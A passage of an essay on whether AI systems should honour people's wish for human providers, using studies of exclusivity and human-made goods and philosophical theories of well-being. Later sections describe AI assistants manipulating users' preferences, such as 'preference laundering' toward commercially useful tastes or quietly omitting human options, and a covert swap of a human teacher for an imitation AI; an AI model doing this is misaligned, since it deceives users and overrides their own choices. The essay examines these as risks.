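The economist Alex Imas thinks that human involvement will keep its value even when machines can copy the product. Part of his case in *What will be scarce?* rests on experiments about exclusivity. In *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (2020), Imas and Madarász auctioned custom T-shirts to groups of four bidders. The average bid was almost twice as high when the experimenters had barred two other people at random as when they had barred nobody. Barring the people who liked the shirt least hardly changed the bids. So bidders seem to have valued having something that others wanted and could not get.

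Imas later wrote that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" in this work, but that describes only the auctions. In a second experiment, where people did not compete for the shirt, barring others raised the price they would pay by nearly 50%. Neither experiment compared a human maker with a machine, so on their own they don't show whether people want human work.

The link to AI comes from Imas's experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. But Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that for AI prints it made "no difference" whether there was one copy or 500. The two accounts conflict unless the 21% was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or Imas had another version of the experiment in mind. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value when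 a person made the print.

This could happen even if nobody wanted a human maker as such. Suppose prints from large editions sell for $10 whether a person or an AI made them. At the essay's percentages, the only copy of a human print would sell for $14.40 and the only copy of an AI print for $12.10. The human print would be worth 19% more only because buyers believed an AI could always produce another like its own. Isolating the wish for a human maker would require comparing the prices of a large human edition and a large AI edition, where rarity plays no part.

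Imas offered Patel another explanation for why a human-made print loses value when there are 500 copies instead of one, which is that the buyer no longer feels connected to the artist. If he is right, buyers value rarity because it makes that connection more personal, not for its own sake. One could test this by making an AI print credibly unrepeatable, perhaps by destroying the model that produced it. Buyers who only wanted something rare would bid as much for that print as for the artist's, while those who wanted a connection to a person would bid less.

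Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy, whose attention or warmth he regards as part of what people value. That may well be true, but the experiments on exclusivity give it little support, since a patient's wish for a nurse at her bedside does not usually depend on other patients being unable to have one.

His opening example is Starbucks, which has rolled back some automation and is hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. This is evidence from a real market, but it doesn't separate the appeal of human baristas from that of ceramic cups and better seats, which an automated café could also offer.

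### A market with both kinds of maker

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used an experimental market to change what buyers knew about a maker while holding everything else the same, which is seldom possible in real markets. In the first study, 296 people designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent and then bought games from one another. In the second, 180 people with jobs in creative industries designed games, and in the third, 549 new participants only bought them. The human designs competed with games that an AI had designed with no human input.

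Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it came from. A random draw then set the price, and buyers paid it only if it was below their stated maximum, so they gained nothing by overstating or understating that maximum.

In the first study, people offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by human designers. Games by professional designers also sold for less than the AI's. The AI's games therefore had the advantage in quality, and the studies tested whether buyers would give up some of that quality for a human designer. Across the studies, buyers who did not know whether the designer was human or AI offered 6.8 cents more for AI games, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance.

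Two checks make this result hard to dismiss. Buyers who had seen the labels remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had not overlooked them. Buyers without labels could not tell AI games from human-designed ones, giving AI games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human games 58.2%.

The third study also tested whether buyers wanted human-made games out of concern for the designer's earnings, a motive that Friis and Riley's survey does not rule out. Some buyers learned that the human designer would receive what they offered, and others learned that the designer's pay would not depend on it. This made no difference either, so concern for the designer's earnings did not raise demand for human games, at least when the sums were a few dimes and the designer was a stranger.

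The experiment found no effect, but a rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the data are compatible with an average premium for human design of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what a human-designed game sold for. An average can also hide a minority with a strong preference. If a tenth of buyers would have paid 40 cents more for a human-designed game and everyone else was indifferent, the average premium would be 4 cents. This experiment could easily have missed a premium of that size, though those buyers might be enough to provide a human game designer with a living.

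The coding agent wrote the code for every game, so the human label meant that a person had come up with the ideas and directed the AI. Buyers who care about wholly human work had no such game to choose.

The kind of product also matters. Granulo and colleagues found in 2021 that people prefer human labour more strongly for symbolic products, which people use to express something about themselves. That gives little reason to expect a premium for a game that someone plays alone for a minute. A premium is more likely for a print on the living-room wall, and Imas describes higher bids for a human artist's only print. The evidence since 2021 therefore doesn't overturn the finding, but it makes it harder to assume that a human label will sell everyday goods. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results carry over to markets dominated by stars, such as music or books, and they note that familiarity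 with a particular producer might create a premium that a label does not.

### Whether the wish fades with experience

Beliefs about quality can change quickly. Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected theirs to sell for 17 cents more. Both groups reversed their forecasts as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before playing it. People who ask for a human because they think humans do better work may change their minds just as fast once they see a machine do it well.

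It is harder to establish whether a wish for a human as such would fade. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. This could mean that experience weakens the preference for humans, but it could equally mean that people who like automation were the first to try it. The moralization research gives some support to the second explanation, since people who strongly oppose AI on moral grounds go on to use it less. If experience does change minds, these opponents are the least likely to get that experience. Experience can also turn people against automation. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people quickly abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

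Comparing older studies with newer ones is not a good way to tell whether a preference for human providers is fading, because the products differ. Consumers in Granulo and colleagues' 2021 study, for example, were not choosing among the same things as buyers of computer games in 2026. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years as machines took over services they use.

People who want what is rare would respond to automation differently from people who prefer human work. If machines did nearly all teaching, human teachers would be rare, and people who care about exclusivity might want one more than they do now. Rising prices for the last few cello teachers would then be poor evidence that people value being taught by a person.

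### The missing price

For the services people are most reluctant to automate, these studies do not measure how much worse the human option could get before people switched to the machine. Friis and Riley told people that the machine was better and cheaper, which could mean a discount of 5% or 95%. A parent who finds machine childcare repugnant would give the same score on a seven-point scale whether she would refuse it at any price or accept it if the alternative were giving up her job.

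Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was a one-time payment of $10, and for mental health and emotional support, 43.9% of answers were zero. People who answered zero may want a human counsellor, or they may not want counselling at all.

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs people will pay to keep human. He proposed collecting it with conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in price and several other features, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much people would pay for each feature. For example, people could choose between a medical visit where a machine does everything and one where a doctor delivers the diagnosis and offers support. The difference in what they would pay is the value they place on the doctor's role. This would help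 separate the different things people can mean when they ask for a human doctor.

Auctions can directly measure what people will pay for symbolic goods. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered an auction of artworks and mugs printed with poems, in which only some bidders learn whether a person or an AI made the work. Any difference between the two groups' bids would be in real money.

Auctions are less useful when choosing a human means getting a worse result. In most of these studies, people give up little or no quality by choosing a human, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's market they only had to accept a slightly duller minute. But a patient who insists on a human surgeon may face a higher risk of complications. Researchers cannot ethically sell people worse operations to find out how much risk they would accept, so they will have to ask about hypothetical trade-offs or observe what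 patients choose when a hospital offers both human and AI surgeons and publishes the results of each.

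## The case from satisfying preferences

If people's lives go better when they get what they want, an AI that promotes well-being has to care who gives Ana her cello lessons. The argument is short:

1. A person's life goes better to the extent that her preferences are fulfilled.
2. People have preferences about processes as well as results.
3. So an AI that promotes people's well-being must count their process preferences.

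Premise 2 is hard to deny. The evidence on how firmly people hold such preferences is mixed, but the argument only requires an AI to take into account the preferences people actually have.

Premise 1 is the preference-satisfaction view. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) reviews the reasons for believing it. It is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The view can also explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. For someone with no interest at all in either, it is at least as plausible that having them would do her no good as that it would benefit her.

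The argument needs only the weaker claim that getting what they want is one of the things that make people's lives go better. How much weight a wish should have is a separate question. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, distinguish between the view that a thing must be desired to be valuable and the view that desire is the measure of how valuable it is. Someone who accepts only the first view could agree that Ana's wish for a human teacher matters, but deny that it would matter twice as much if she wanted one twice as badly.

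Satisfying a preference does not always benefit the person who has it. Heathwood quotes Robert Adams on people who tell the truth even when doing so harms them greatly and benefits nobody. If Ana paid for lessons from a human teacher on principle and got nothing out of them, the teacher might not be improving her life. An assistant would still have reason to book him, out of respect for her choice about how to spend her own money and evenings rather than concern for her welfare.

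### What a human teacher is worth to Ana

Suppose a lesson with the AI tutor costs $5 and is worth $60 to Ana, all of it for what she learns. A lesson with the teacher is worth $50 for what she learns and another $30 because a person gives it. The AI lesson leaves her 60 − 5 = $55 better off. If the teacher charges *p*, his lesson leaves her 50 + 30 − *p* = 80 − *p* better off. She does better with the teacher if he charges less than 80 − 55 = $25.

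| Teacher's price | Ana's gain with the AI | Ana's gain with the teacher | Better for Ana | Choice if only learning counts | Choice if her wish is absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $55 | $60 | Teacher | AI | Teacher |
| $40 | $55 | $40 | AI | AI | Teacher |

If the teacher charges $20, an optimiser that counts only learning values his lesson at 50 − 20 = $30 and books the AI, which leaves Ana $5 a lesson worse off than the teacher would. It would book the AI even if the teacher worked for free, and would switch only if he paid her more than $5 a lesson. An optimiser that treats her wish for a human teacher as absolute ignores how much that wish is worth to her, so it books the teacher even at $40 and leaves her $15 worse off than the AI would.

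Counting Ana's wish for a human teacher correctly does not guarantee the teacher any pupils. If the AI improves until its lesson is worth $75 to Ana, she gains $70 from it, and the teacher has to charge less than $10 to keep her, even though she wants a human teacher as much as before.

At a price of $20, an assistant may only need to find out whether having a human teacher is worth more than $25 a lesson to her, not the exact figure. If its best guess is between $10 and $40, it should probably ask.

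The example also assumes that Ana can put learning, money and human contact on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think people are usually willing to do this in narrow choices such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In other choices, the options are good in such different ways that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. If Ana found the two lessons equally good, taking $2 off the teacher's price would settle the matter. If it didn't, that would be one sign that she was facing this kind of choice. An assistant that still assigned her a figure of $30 would be deciding for her how the lessons compare.

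### If she never finds out

Suppose Ana takes her lessons by video at $20 each, and the company that runs them replaces her teacher with an AI that looks and sounds just like him. She never finds out. The lessons feel the same to her, except that she learns a little faster.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes two theories that have opposite implications for this case. Preference-Hedonism counts only a person's preferences about the features of her life she can detect by introspection. Ana still gets whatever she got from feeling that a person is teaching her, and the teaching in each lesson is now worth $10 more to her, so on this theory the company has made her better off.

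Under the Success Theory, all of Ana's preferences about her own life count, whether or not she can tell that they are fulfilled. Parfit's example is a strong wish not to be deceived, which other people can frustrate without the person noticing. Who teaches Ana is a fact about her life, so her preference about it counts. She therefore loses $30 and gains $10 per lesson, which leaves her $20 worse off each time.

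Heathwood discusses a requirement that nothing can benefit a person unless it affects her awareness or experience. Its critics cite the undiscovered affair, which many people think harms the deceived spouse. In Ana's case, the requirement helps the company less than it might seem to. If she benefits only when her wish is fulfilled *and* she is aware of it, the imitation teacher still leaves her without the $30, because her wish is not fulfilled. The swap is harmless only if believing that a person is teaching her is enough to benefit her.

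Those who think the swap harms her can argue that if she found out, she would probably think something had been wrong for two years, not just that she had received bad news today. A hedonist can reply that she may be mistaken about those two years. Her experience cannot settle the dispute, because both sides agree about everything she felt.

The choice of theory matters in practice for an AI that acts on it. A system that accepted Preference-Hedonism would have a reason to replace every human provider it could imitate undetected, as long as it did the job even slightly better. Disclosure rules might still forbid this, since lying to a customer can be wrong even if it leaves her no worse off.

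### Preferences that rest on mistakes

Heathwood describes a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. Preference theorists usually respond to such cases by counting only the preferences a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes a similar distinction from the economist John Harsanyi. A person's manifest preferences are those she shows in her behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind.

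This repair can reduce a process preference without eliminating it. Suppose $20 of Ana's $30 depends on her false belief that the teacher enjoys hearing her improve. Her informed preference for him is then worth $10, and he is the better choice only if he charges less than $5.

It doesn't follow that her assistant should switch her to the AI. Harsanyi thought we could correct someone's preferences if we believed she would approve once she knew about the mistake. Telling her is the most reliable way to find out whether she would approve, although an assistant might reasonably hesitate to tell her this.

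Idealising people's preferences also causes problems. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who observed that he might want caviar if he had an educated palate, but that serving it to him now wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, if Ana were fully informed and had heard every living cellist, she might want a severe specialist in Baroque bowing, but the actual Ana would be miserable with him.

Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed Ana would want for her uninformed self. But the informed Ana might despise her uninformed self and wish her ill. If we stipulate that she wants what is good for her uninformed self, the explanation becomes circular, because it relies on the idea of what is good for someone, which it was meant to explain.

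Heathwood's simpler answer is to keep the theory unchanged. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man who craves it, but bad for him overall because being ill frustrates so many of his other desires. Ana's case works the same way. She wants a person to teach her and wants him to care, but her teacher fulfils only the first desire. We can see that without working out what an idealised Ana would want.

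Whichever answer is right, an AI should not treat disagreement as ignorance. Ana knows that the AI teaches the cello better and costs less, and she still wants the human teacher. To dismiss her wish as an error because no well-informed person could care who teaches the cello, an AI would need to identify something she is mistaken about.

Full information would not remove every odd preference either. Parfit takes from John Rawls the case of a man who knows he could do great work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. A preference theorist who accepts that counting grass is best for this man will have no difficulty with Ana's case. A theorist who doesn't accept it needs a standard of what is worth wanting that does not come from preferences, such as the one perfectionists offer.

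### What the neighbours want

The neighbours do not take music lessons, but they want the town to keep its human music teachers. It is not clear that keeping the teachers would make the neighbours any better off.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of him again. If every fulfilled desire improves the life of the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. The Success Theory avoids this result by counting only desires about one's own life. A neighbour who wants Ana to have a human teacher, but never hears whether she does, is in much the same position as Parfit.

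She can't get around this by saying that she wants to live the life of someone whose town has human teachers. Parfit considers an exile who wants to live the life of someone whose children are doing well, and answers that this is not really a desire about the exile's own life. But he thinks the case is different for a parent who tried to give his children a good start. If the children fail because of the parent's mistakes, one of the parent's projects has failed, even if he never learns of it. A neighbour who spent twenty years building up the town's music school would have a similar stake in whether people still teach there.

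Some philosophers think the Success Theory excludes too much. Heathwood points out that sports fans can want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and it seems odd to deny that a win benefits them. Lukas goes further in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defending a theory on which all of a person's desires, including those about strangers, are relevant to her welfare.

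Even if the neighbours do benefit, it's doubtful that their benefit should help decide how Ana learns the cello. Suppose the teacher charges $40, so that Ana is $15 better off with the AI, and that each of ten neighbours would value it at $2 a lesson if she went to the teacher. A system that plans services for the whole town might add everyone's utilities together:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

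As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Harsanyi proved that a system must use a formula of this kind if it and everyone involved satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and it prefers whatever they all prefer. With equal weights, sending Ana to the teacher scores −15 + 20 = +5. So the system would steer her towards the lesson that is worse for her, because other people would like her to live that way.

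The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) argued against counting such external preferences. He thought utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. But if it also counts what people want for others, Ana's chances of getting what she wants depend on what the neighbours think of her way of life. He called this a form of double counting. *Preference*, an entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, gives the example that my wish to be rich and your wish to be rich should both count, but my wish that you be poor should not.

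H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the neighbours' external preferences would be *under*counting, because it would deny equal weight to something they want. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, and notes that Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

Dworkin mainly argues that some external preferences contradict the reason for counting preferences at all. A Nazi, for example, wants fewer of Jews' preferences fulfilled because they are Jews. Utilitarians weigh everyone's preferences equally, so they cannot be neutral about a wish to abandon equal weighing.

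The neighbours, by contrast, can want human teachers in the town while regarding Ana as their equal in every way. Chang mentions C. Edwin Baker's proposal to exclude only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. Under that proposal, the neighbours' wish would still count.

Harsanyi at first counted people's personal preferences, including altruistic ones, but not their moral preferences. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. On this view the neighbours' fondness for the teacher would count, but a moral conviction that people should learn from people would not. Harsanyi later endorsed excluding all external preferences, which would rule out the neighbours' fondness as well.

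Robert Goodin calls such rules "input filters" because they exclude certain preferences before we add preferences up. He argues that if we add up preferences out of equal respect for everyone, that respect also limits which preferences we can include.

Chang would exclude all external preferences. A planner who counts them is partly carrying out other people's moral views because they are popular, and sacrificing people who do not share them. Excluding these preferences seems right for Ana's lessons, because otherwise how much of her own welfare she has to give up would depend on the size of the neighbourhood.

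But Chang rejects Dworkin's suggestion that we should also ignore personal preferences that grow out of moral beliefs. Environmentalists may recycle because of their convictions, and it would be strange to ignore their satisfaction and try to get them to recycle less. Similarly, if a neighbour believes that people ought to be taught by people, her preference for a human teacher for her own son can count in full.

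The neighbours' wish probably contains several personal preferences. One neighbour may like hearing pupils practise on summer evenings, and another may want a teacher to be there when her daughter is old enough for lessons. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy reports that critics doubt anyone can draw a clear line between personal and external preferences, and drawing one here would be difficult.

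The calculation leaves out the neighbours' external wishes, but the neighbours can still act on them. If each of the ten paid $1.60 towards a lesson, Ana would pay $24 instead of $40 and gain $56 with the teacher, $1 more than with the AI. Each neighbour would get something worth $2 for $1.60. Chang's theory allows any change that everyone prefers.

The teacher's wish to teach is about his own life, so it passes all of these filters. A planner for the whole town should count it, though not as a claim on Ana in particular. If he enjoys teaching her enough to do it for $24, he can lower his price and they will both be better off.

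### Is it a kind of discrimination?

A customer who refuses to be taught by a black cellist also has a preference about who does the work. He may hold it no matter how well the cellist teaches, so it is a process preference by the same definition as Ana's. An AI that counted every process preference would have to count his, so anyone who relies on the argument from preference satisfaction has to explain how his preference differs from Ana's.

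The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whom Chang cites, distinguishes preferences that are immoral in themselves from those that are immoral because of what happens when people act on them. The clearest cases of the first kind rest on the false judgement that some people are worth less than others. Ana makes no such judgement.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because Alexander also condemns the belief that certain roles are morally proper only for men or only for women, even when it doesn't imply that either sex is worth less. "Only humans should teach music" looks uncomfortably similar. But women who are shut out of a profession lose income, standing and a life they may have wanted, while the AI tutor loses nothing when Ana turns it down, if it has no interests.

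The defence therefore depends on AI systems not being harmed by exclusion. If some future system had interests of its own and could suffer from being excluded, Ana could no longer defend her preference by pointing out that it has no victim. She would need another defence, and she might have one, since people may choose their friends and spouses for reasons that would be unacceptable in an employer.

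The defence also doesn't cover everyone who asks for a human. A pupil who rejects the AI tutor because it speaks with a Nigerian accent, and would reject a Nigerian teacher too, has the same prejudice as the first customer. And a preference for human judges or drivers can harm people even though it insults nobody.

### Making Ana stop caring

An AI that tries to fulfil people's preferences can change either the world or the preferences. Suppose the teacher charges $40 and Ana takes the AI lessons, which leave her $55 better off. So far, an unfulfilled wish has counted for nothing in this example. What Parfit calls Summative theories add up a person's fulfilled desires and subtract the unfulfilled ones, so Ana's unfulfilled wish would lower her total, say by $10, and her lessons would score $45.

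If the AI could make her stop caring who teaches her, its lessons would score $55. If it could make her like having a machine teacher as much as she now likes having a human one, they would score 60 + 30 − 5 = $85, which is more than she could get from any human teacher who charged for lessons.

Parfit shows what is wrong with this by imagining an addictive drug. You wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which gives neither pleasure nor pain, and you always have enough of the drug. Summative theories imply that whoever makes you an addict benefits you, because he gives you thousands of strong desires and fulfils them all.

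He replies that we should count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer not to become addicts, and Ana would presumably prefer that nobody re-engineer her taste in teachers. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a related point about a pill that would raise a happy person's lifetime well-being but make her abandon her goals, career and loved ones. Taking it could be worse for her if she would rather keep her current attachments.

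One could also say that it is good to fulfil the desires people already have, but not to add new ones just to fulfil them. This handles the case of the addict and the case where Ana has learned to love machines. It still doesn't stop an AI from removing her wish for a human, because once the wish is gone there is nothing left to fulfil. Her global preferences, which are about her life as a whole, do protect her if she has any on the subject. But Heathwood points out that some people never form such preferences, and an AI could reshape their tastes without going against any.

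Micah Carroll and colleagues state the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A standard model of an AI's decisions scores each step with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently cares about. The same AI lesson can score badly under the θ Ana has today and well under the θ she would have after a month of nudging, and the AI's behaviour helps determine which θ she develops. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when an AI can change what people care about.

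In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also judge a medical treatment differently depending on whether the same odds are presented as survival or mortality. An assistant that books a trial month with the AI tutor may therefore create the preference it then reports, even if nobody intends this. It can also influence Ana by choosing between two true descriptions of her teacher: "half as fast and far more expensive" or "a cellist who has taught here for thirty years".

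The danger is greater when the company behind an AI profits from the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes systems that gradually shift what users want in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. It calls this "preference laundering", a confusing term because Goodin uses nearly the same phrase for filtering out objectionable preferences. A company that sells AI tutoring benefits if pupils don't mind whether a person or an AI teaches them. An association of cello teachers would have the opposite interest, and an AI assistant it provided could be just as manipulative.

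Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, and that alignment should therefore govern this influence. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation, and endorsed by the people themselves on reflection. If Ana tries the AI tutor, knows what it is and finds that she no longer misses the teacher, the change in her preferences seems to meet these conditions. It doesn't meet them if her assistant stops mentioning human teachers until she forgets about them.

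The condition that Ana endorse the change has to be applied carefully, because once she had stopped caring, she would probably be glad of the change. Parfit gives the example of staying home one evening to read *King Lear* and never regretting the party he missed. If he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. So Ana's lack of regret afterwards doesn't show that the change was good for her. Her approval beforehand, knowing what the assistant was going to do, would be better evidence.

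Ana's preferences can also change without anyone manipulating her. If the last teacher in town retires and she slowly comes to prefer the tutor, she is getting everything she wants. Heathwood notes that such a situation can still seem unfortunate, and that the preference-satisfaction view may be unable to explain why.

### Asking why she wants a teacher

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see problems like these as a reason to stop aligning AI to preferences. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which combines four claims: that people act roughly to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their summed preferences.

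Part of their criticism concerns how AI systems represent what people want. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score, usually assumes that the value of a whole sequence of events ξ is a sum of rewards:

*U*(ξ) = Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Each reward depends only on the state of the world *s* and the action *a* at time *t*. If the description of the state includes how well Ana plays the Bach suite but not who taught her, the reward for playing it can't depend on her teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about keeping a promise, which matters only because of something that happened earlier. Designers can add the missing history, but only if they realise that someone cares about it.

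A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose Ana's teacher retires and her AI assistant has to choose a replacement. If she preferred him because she likes learning from people, the assistant should find another human teacher. If she stayed out of loyalty to him, that loyalty wouldn't extend to another teacher, and the AI tutor may now suit her best. Her past choices are the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell which replacement she would want just from her ranking of him above the AI tutor.

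Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant rather than aim to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what Ana wants in a new situation. If she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It lets her values change but does not manipulate them, and it respects other people's values too. Everyone with a stake should help decide what the ideal requires. The neighbours would then have a say in the general rules for assistants, such as whether assistants must mention local teachers, but not in which lesson Ana books.

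This handles Ana's case better than the optimisers did, but partly because it leaves questions open. An assistant told to "respect her values" still has to learn from Ana whether a human teacher is worth $25 a lesson to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this when they separate learning a user's preferences from learning how to assist her in light of them.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick" models of value to give AI systems a fuller picture of what people care about. These models record why something matters to people and how it fits with their other values and with shared norms. They should make it possible to distinguish a lasting value from a fad, an addiction or the result of social pressure.

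They argue that repaired preferences already depend on outside judgements of this kind. Anyone who counts only informed preferences has to decide what full information is, and a preference ranking doesn't contain the answer.

In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult decision and asks what they pay attention to when they make it. One question was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her that the Bible says not to. On reflection, they cared about things such as whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. An AI given only their first answer would have quoted scripture, but one also given the concern behind it could help her find someone to talk to. The method can uncover a wish for human involvement that people did not mention at first. Participants then judged which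 values were wiser in which situations, and 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair.

Edelman and colleagues also worry about markets in which AI companions price out human connection. They suggest AI intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay providers according to how much they helped those consumers flourish by the consumers' own values. A music teacher might do well if his pupils valued learning from a person. But Edelman and colleagues also promise not to impose any particular vision of flourishing, which is hard to reconcile with their describing relationships with AI companions as "less meaningful", a description some users would dispute.

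Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models remain mostly theoretical. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that asking communities to state their values puts the burden on them and may favour those already well organised. For example, a conservatory could explain at length why human teaching matters, while a part-time teacher in a small town might never hear about the consultation.

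Thick models could also serve some people worse than a plain preference ranking would. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from other signals, such as tastes. If Ana tells an interviewer that she wants a human teacher because of a tradition that passes from one player to the next, a thick model will classify her reason as a value. If she says she just likes a human teacher better, the model may classify her reason as a taste and give it little weight, although she would pay the same $30 either way. A good assistant would book the teacher at $20 without requiring a better reason.

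## The case from human excellence and achievement

Suppose that twenty years after the last cello teacher in Ana's town retires, nobody there makes music and nobody minds. A perfectionist, unlike a preference theorist, can easily explain what is wrong with this. These people are worse off without making music, even though they don't miss it.

The perfectionist argument for protecting participation has three premises and a conclusion:

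1. Developing and using human capacities is good for people, whether or not they want to do it.
2. It remains good for them when a machine could do the same task better.
3. If people hand everything over to AI systems, they lose many of their occasions for doing it.
4. So there is reason to keep such occasions, whether or not anyone asks for them.

Premise 2 is the hardest to defend. The argument also protects recipients less directly than participants, because it concerns what people do. It gives Ana a reason to play and the teacher a reason to teach, but it gives Ana no reason to choose him over a better tutor.

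### Why using one's abilities might be good

Most people would hesitate to spend their lives in the illusions of the experience machine. Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) suggests that this is because they want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. In 1989, he argued that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. A preference theorist would say instead that it is good for people because they want it. On Nozick's account, someone who stopped wanting this connection would still lose a great deal without it, whereas on the preference theorist's account she would lose nothing.

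An AI that writes a woman's novel for her is closer to what Nozick called a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced, than to his experience machine, because the novel is real. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. But he did not explain why doing something should be better than getting the same result from a machine.

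The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter is not. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with only one arm, though not for most people. The product itself need not be valuable, since there is no value in merely standing on top of a mountain. In Bradford's view, achievements are valuable because they use two capacities characteristic of human beings: the will, which difficulty calls on, and reason, which competence calls on.

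Bradford points out that people already bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere. Hobbies are good evidence of what people think is worth doing for its own sake, and many popular ones are hard. One might object that washing clothes in a basin is also hard, yet nobody has reason to take it up. Bradford replies that it has some value, but that people have more valuable achievements to pursue and more pressing things to do. Her reply has the odd implication that the case against washing clothes by hand is weaker in a highly automated world, where people have fewer pressing things to do.

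Her emphasis on difficulty causes problems in other cases. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a poet who effortlessly writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration. If the value of achievement comes partly from exercising the will, these poems seem to lack that source of value. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. The brother has time and encouragement and becomes famous. The sister has to fit her writing around housework, and her poems are worse. An account based on difficulty has to count her obstacles in favour of her achievement, even though the problem with her situation is that they kept her from developing her gift.

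Ana's choice of teacher raises the same problem. It is more plausible to value how far she develops her abilities than how difficult her training is. By that standard the AI teacher is better for her, since it takes half as long and she can spend the time she saves on something harder. If difficulty were what mattered, the human teacher would be better because he is slower. Karlan expects people generally to use better training to attempt more, as long as they are well short of human limits.

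Thomas Hurka tries to identify which difficult activities are most valuable. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he suggests that people on the experience machine lack an important good, a rational connection to reality. A person has this connection when she knows things about the world or achieves her goals in it, as long as her success isn't due to luck. Hurka thinks achievements are better when they involve more complex relations between means and ends. His deliberately artificial measure of this complexity gives one unit for each goal a person achieves, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

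Suppose a woman makes a short film with two scenes, each of which needs a script and a set. The two scripts and two sets are four goals worth 1 each. Each scene is worth 1 plus the value of its script and set, which makes 3, and the film is worth 1 plus the value of its two scenes, which makes 7. The total is 17, whereas seven unrelated goals would total 7. If an AI writes the scripts and designs the sets, her scenes are worth 1 each and the film 3, for a total of 5, so she loses 12 of the 17 units by handing over four of the seven goals. If the AI makes the whole film at her request, she gets 1.

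She has also saved time. If she uses it to make four films instead of one, she gets 4 × 5 = 20, more than she had at the start. So even if Hurka is right about what makes achievements valuable, delegation may be good or bad for her, depending on how she uses the time she saves.

### What people lose by delegating

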